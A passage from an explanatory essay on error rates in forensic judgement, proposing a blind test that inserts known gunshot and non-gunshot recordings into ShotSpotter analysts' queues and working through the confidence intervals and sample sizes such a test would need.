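### The 2016 standard and its critics

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists who advised the White House, said that forensic methods that rely on human judgement should have to be tested. It asked for studies in which many examiners judge samples whose correct answers are known, so that courts can learn how often examiners are wrong. Researchers call these black-box studies because they record only the examiners' answers, not how they reached them. By this standard, long experience and a good reputation don't show that a method is accurate.

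Many forensic practitioners and prosecutors objected that the council had dismissed other research that supports their methods, and that an average error rate from volunteers is a poor guide to one examiner's work in one case. The second objection has some merit, because volunteers who know they are being studied may take more care than usual, and the samples may be easier or harder than real evidence. But it is a reason to test people during their ordinary work, as Houston does, rather than to do without error rates.

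There are also practical objections, because a laboratory needs somebody to prepare the cases and has to keep invented evidence out of national databases. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article about the Houston program, says that a laboratory must first have case managers to handle communication between the police and the analysts, because an analyst who can phone the detective would soon discover that the case is invented. But it predicts that the tests will supply the error rates that judges are supposed to consider under the Daubert rule.

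Giving reviewers test cases would be easier at ShotSpotter than it was in Houston. ShotSpotter's software already delivers each event to the analyst's screen, so nobody would have to create fake paperwork or carry a box to a property room. Airports have a similar advantage because their software can insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage.

### A blind test for gunshot analysts

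A test for ShotSpotter's analysts could work like this:

1. Outside testers fire guns, light fireworks and make vehicles backfire in several cities, while the company's own sensors record the sounds. The testers write down what made each one.
2. The software processes the recordings as usual. The testers keep 200 gunshots and 200 other sounds that it would have forwarded to an analyst, along with its labels.
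3. Over 100 days, a program inserts four of these events a day into the live queue at random times, with their original locations and a new date.
4. The analyst decides as usual. If the answer is "gunfire", the system diverts the alert to a log before it reaches the police.
5. The testers, who alone hold the list of right answers, compare it with the log.

The test sounds have to come through the company's sensors, because clean recordings from a shooting range would be too easy and would look different on the screen. Four extra events a day would hardly affect the workload or the base rate, since the analysts publish about 550 alerts a day and also review other sounds. The mix should include many distant single bangs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

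The greatest danger is that a test alert reaches the police and officers rush to a quiet street expecting a gunman. The company could guard against this with two blocks, one on its own server and one in the police dispatch software, and rehearse with announced events first. A test event could also delay a real one by some seconds. The program could withdraw tests when the queue gets long, but it would be better to keep a few, with an extra analyst on duty, so that the results cover the busiest nights, when errors are perhaps most likely.

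The company would also have to keep test sounds out of the database its software learns from and out of the cities' gunfire statistics. Analysts should know that tests take place but not when, as in Houston. Knowing this may make them more careful, but if the tests continue permanently, the extra care becomes part of their normal work. Analysts should be able to report any event they suspect is a test, so that the testers can publish the number of these reports and calculate error rates with and without those events.

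### How many recordings are enough?

Suppose that the analysts wrongly class 10 of the 200 other sounds as gunfire, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If $\hat p$ is the error rate in the test and $n$ the number of recordings, a common formula for the 95 percent interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

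For 10 errors in 200 recordings, the interval for the error rate is 2.7 to 9.0 percent. The next table shows the interval for other numbers of recordings with the same error rate.

| Recordings | Errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 500 | 25 | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% |

Increasing the number of test recordings from 20 to 200 narrows the range of possible error rates a great deal, while going from 500 to 1,000 narrows it much less. Whether 200 is enough depends on what a city wants to know. Suppose the hypothetical machine from the earlier example forwards 950 gunshots and 1,800 other sounds, and the analysts recognise 95 percent of the gunshots. A false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent would give a precision of 95 percent, and a rate of 9 percent would give 85 percent. That range is still ten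 points wide, but it is much narrower than the range of 13 to 95 percent that was consistent with New York's police records for June 2023.

The formula is valid only if the recordings are independent, but sounds from the same place tend to have the same result, as in the Hampton trial. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of recordings by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number from each place and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If the 200 sounds came from 20 places, ten from each, and the correlation were only 0.1, they would give about as much information as 105 independent recordings. The testers should therefore use many places and record only a few sounds at each.

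Because the testers keep the machine labels, the same test would show whether the analysts improve on the software. If the analysts disagree with it on 10 percent of the 400 recordings, as the company's 2021 figure suggests, there would be 40 disagreements. If they were right in 28 of these and wrong in 12, they would raise accuracy on the test recordings by 4 percentage points. Their success rate of 70 percent would have an interval from about 55 to 82 percent, so the true gain would probably be between 1 and 6 points. The test would then show that the review improves accuracy, but not precisely by how much.

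Judging individual analysts takes many more tests. If 20 people shared the 200 other sounds equally, each would hear 10, and one mistake would be consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere between about 2 and 40 percent. Houston aims for blind cases equal to about 5 percent of the monthly output in its firearms section. At the same rate, ShotSpotter would insert about 27 tests a day, and each of the 20 analysts would hear some 250 gunshots and 250 other sounds in a year. The testers wouldn't need 10,000 recordings, because they could play the same 500 to everyone.
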